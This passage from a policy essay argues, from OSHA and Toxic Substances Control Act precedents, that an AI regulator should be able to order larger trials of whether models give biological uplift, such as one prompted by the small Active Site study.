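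OSHA treated weak studies more bluntly, holding those that found no harm to "higher standards of methodological accuracy" than those that did. The justices reported this policy without ruling on whether it was sound. For uplift, it would be fair to give a null result little weight when the interval is wide, but unfair to excuse the same flaws in a trial that found an effect. Small trials that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, and a regulator that relied on them would impose needless safeguards.

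Rules for interpreting trials do not help if a company never runs one, so the most useful response is to require testing. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 offers a model. It lets the EPA order a manufacturer to test a chemical that "may present an unreasonable risk" when existing data are inadequate. In Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency needs only a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting such a risk and does not have to show that the risk is more probable than not.

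Active Site's result would meet that test comfortably, even though it falls well short of proving uplift. The interval does not rule out a doubling, AI probably helped people grow cells, and newer models make fewer mistakes. If a legislature gave an AI regulator the same power, the regulator could order a trial of several hundred people based on a small one, and reserve restrictions on models for cases with better evidence.
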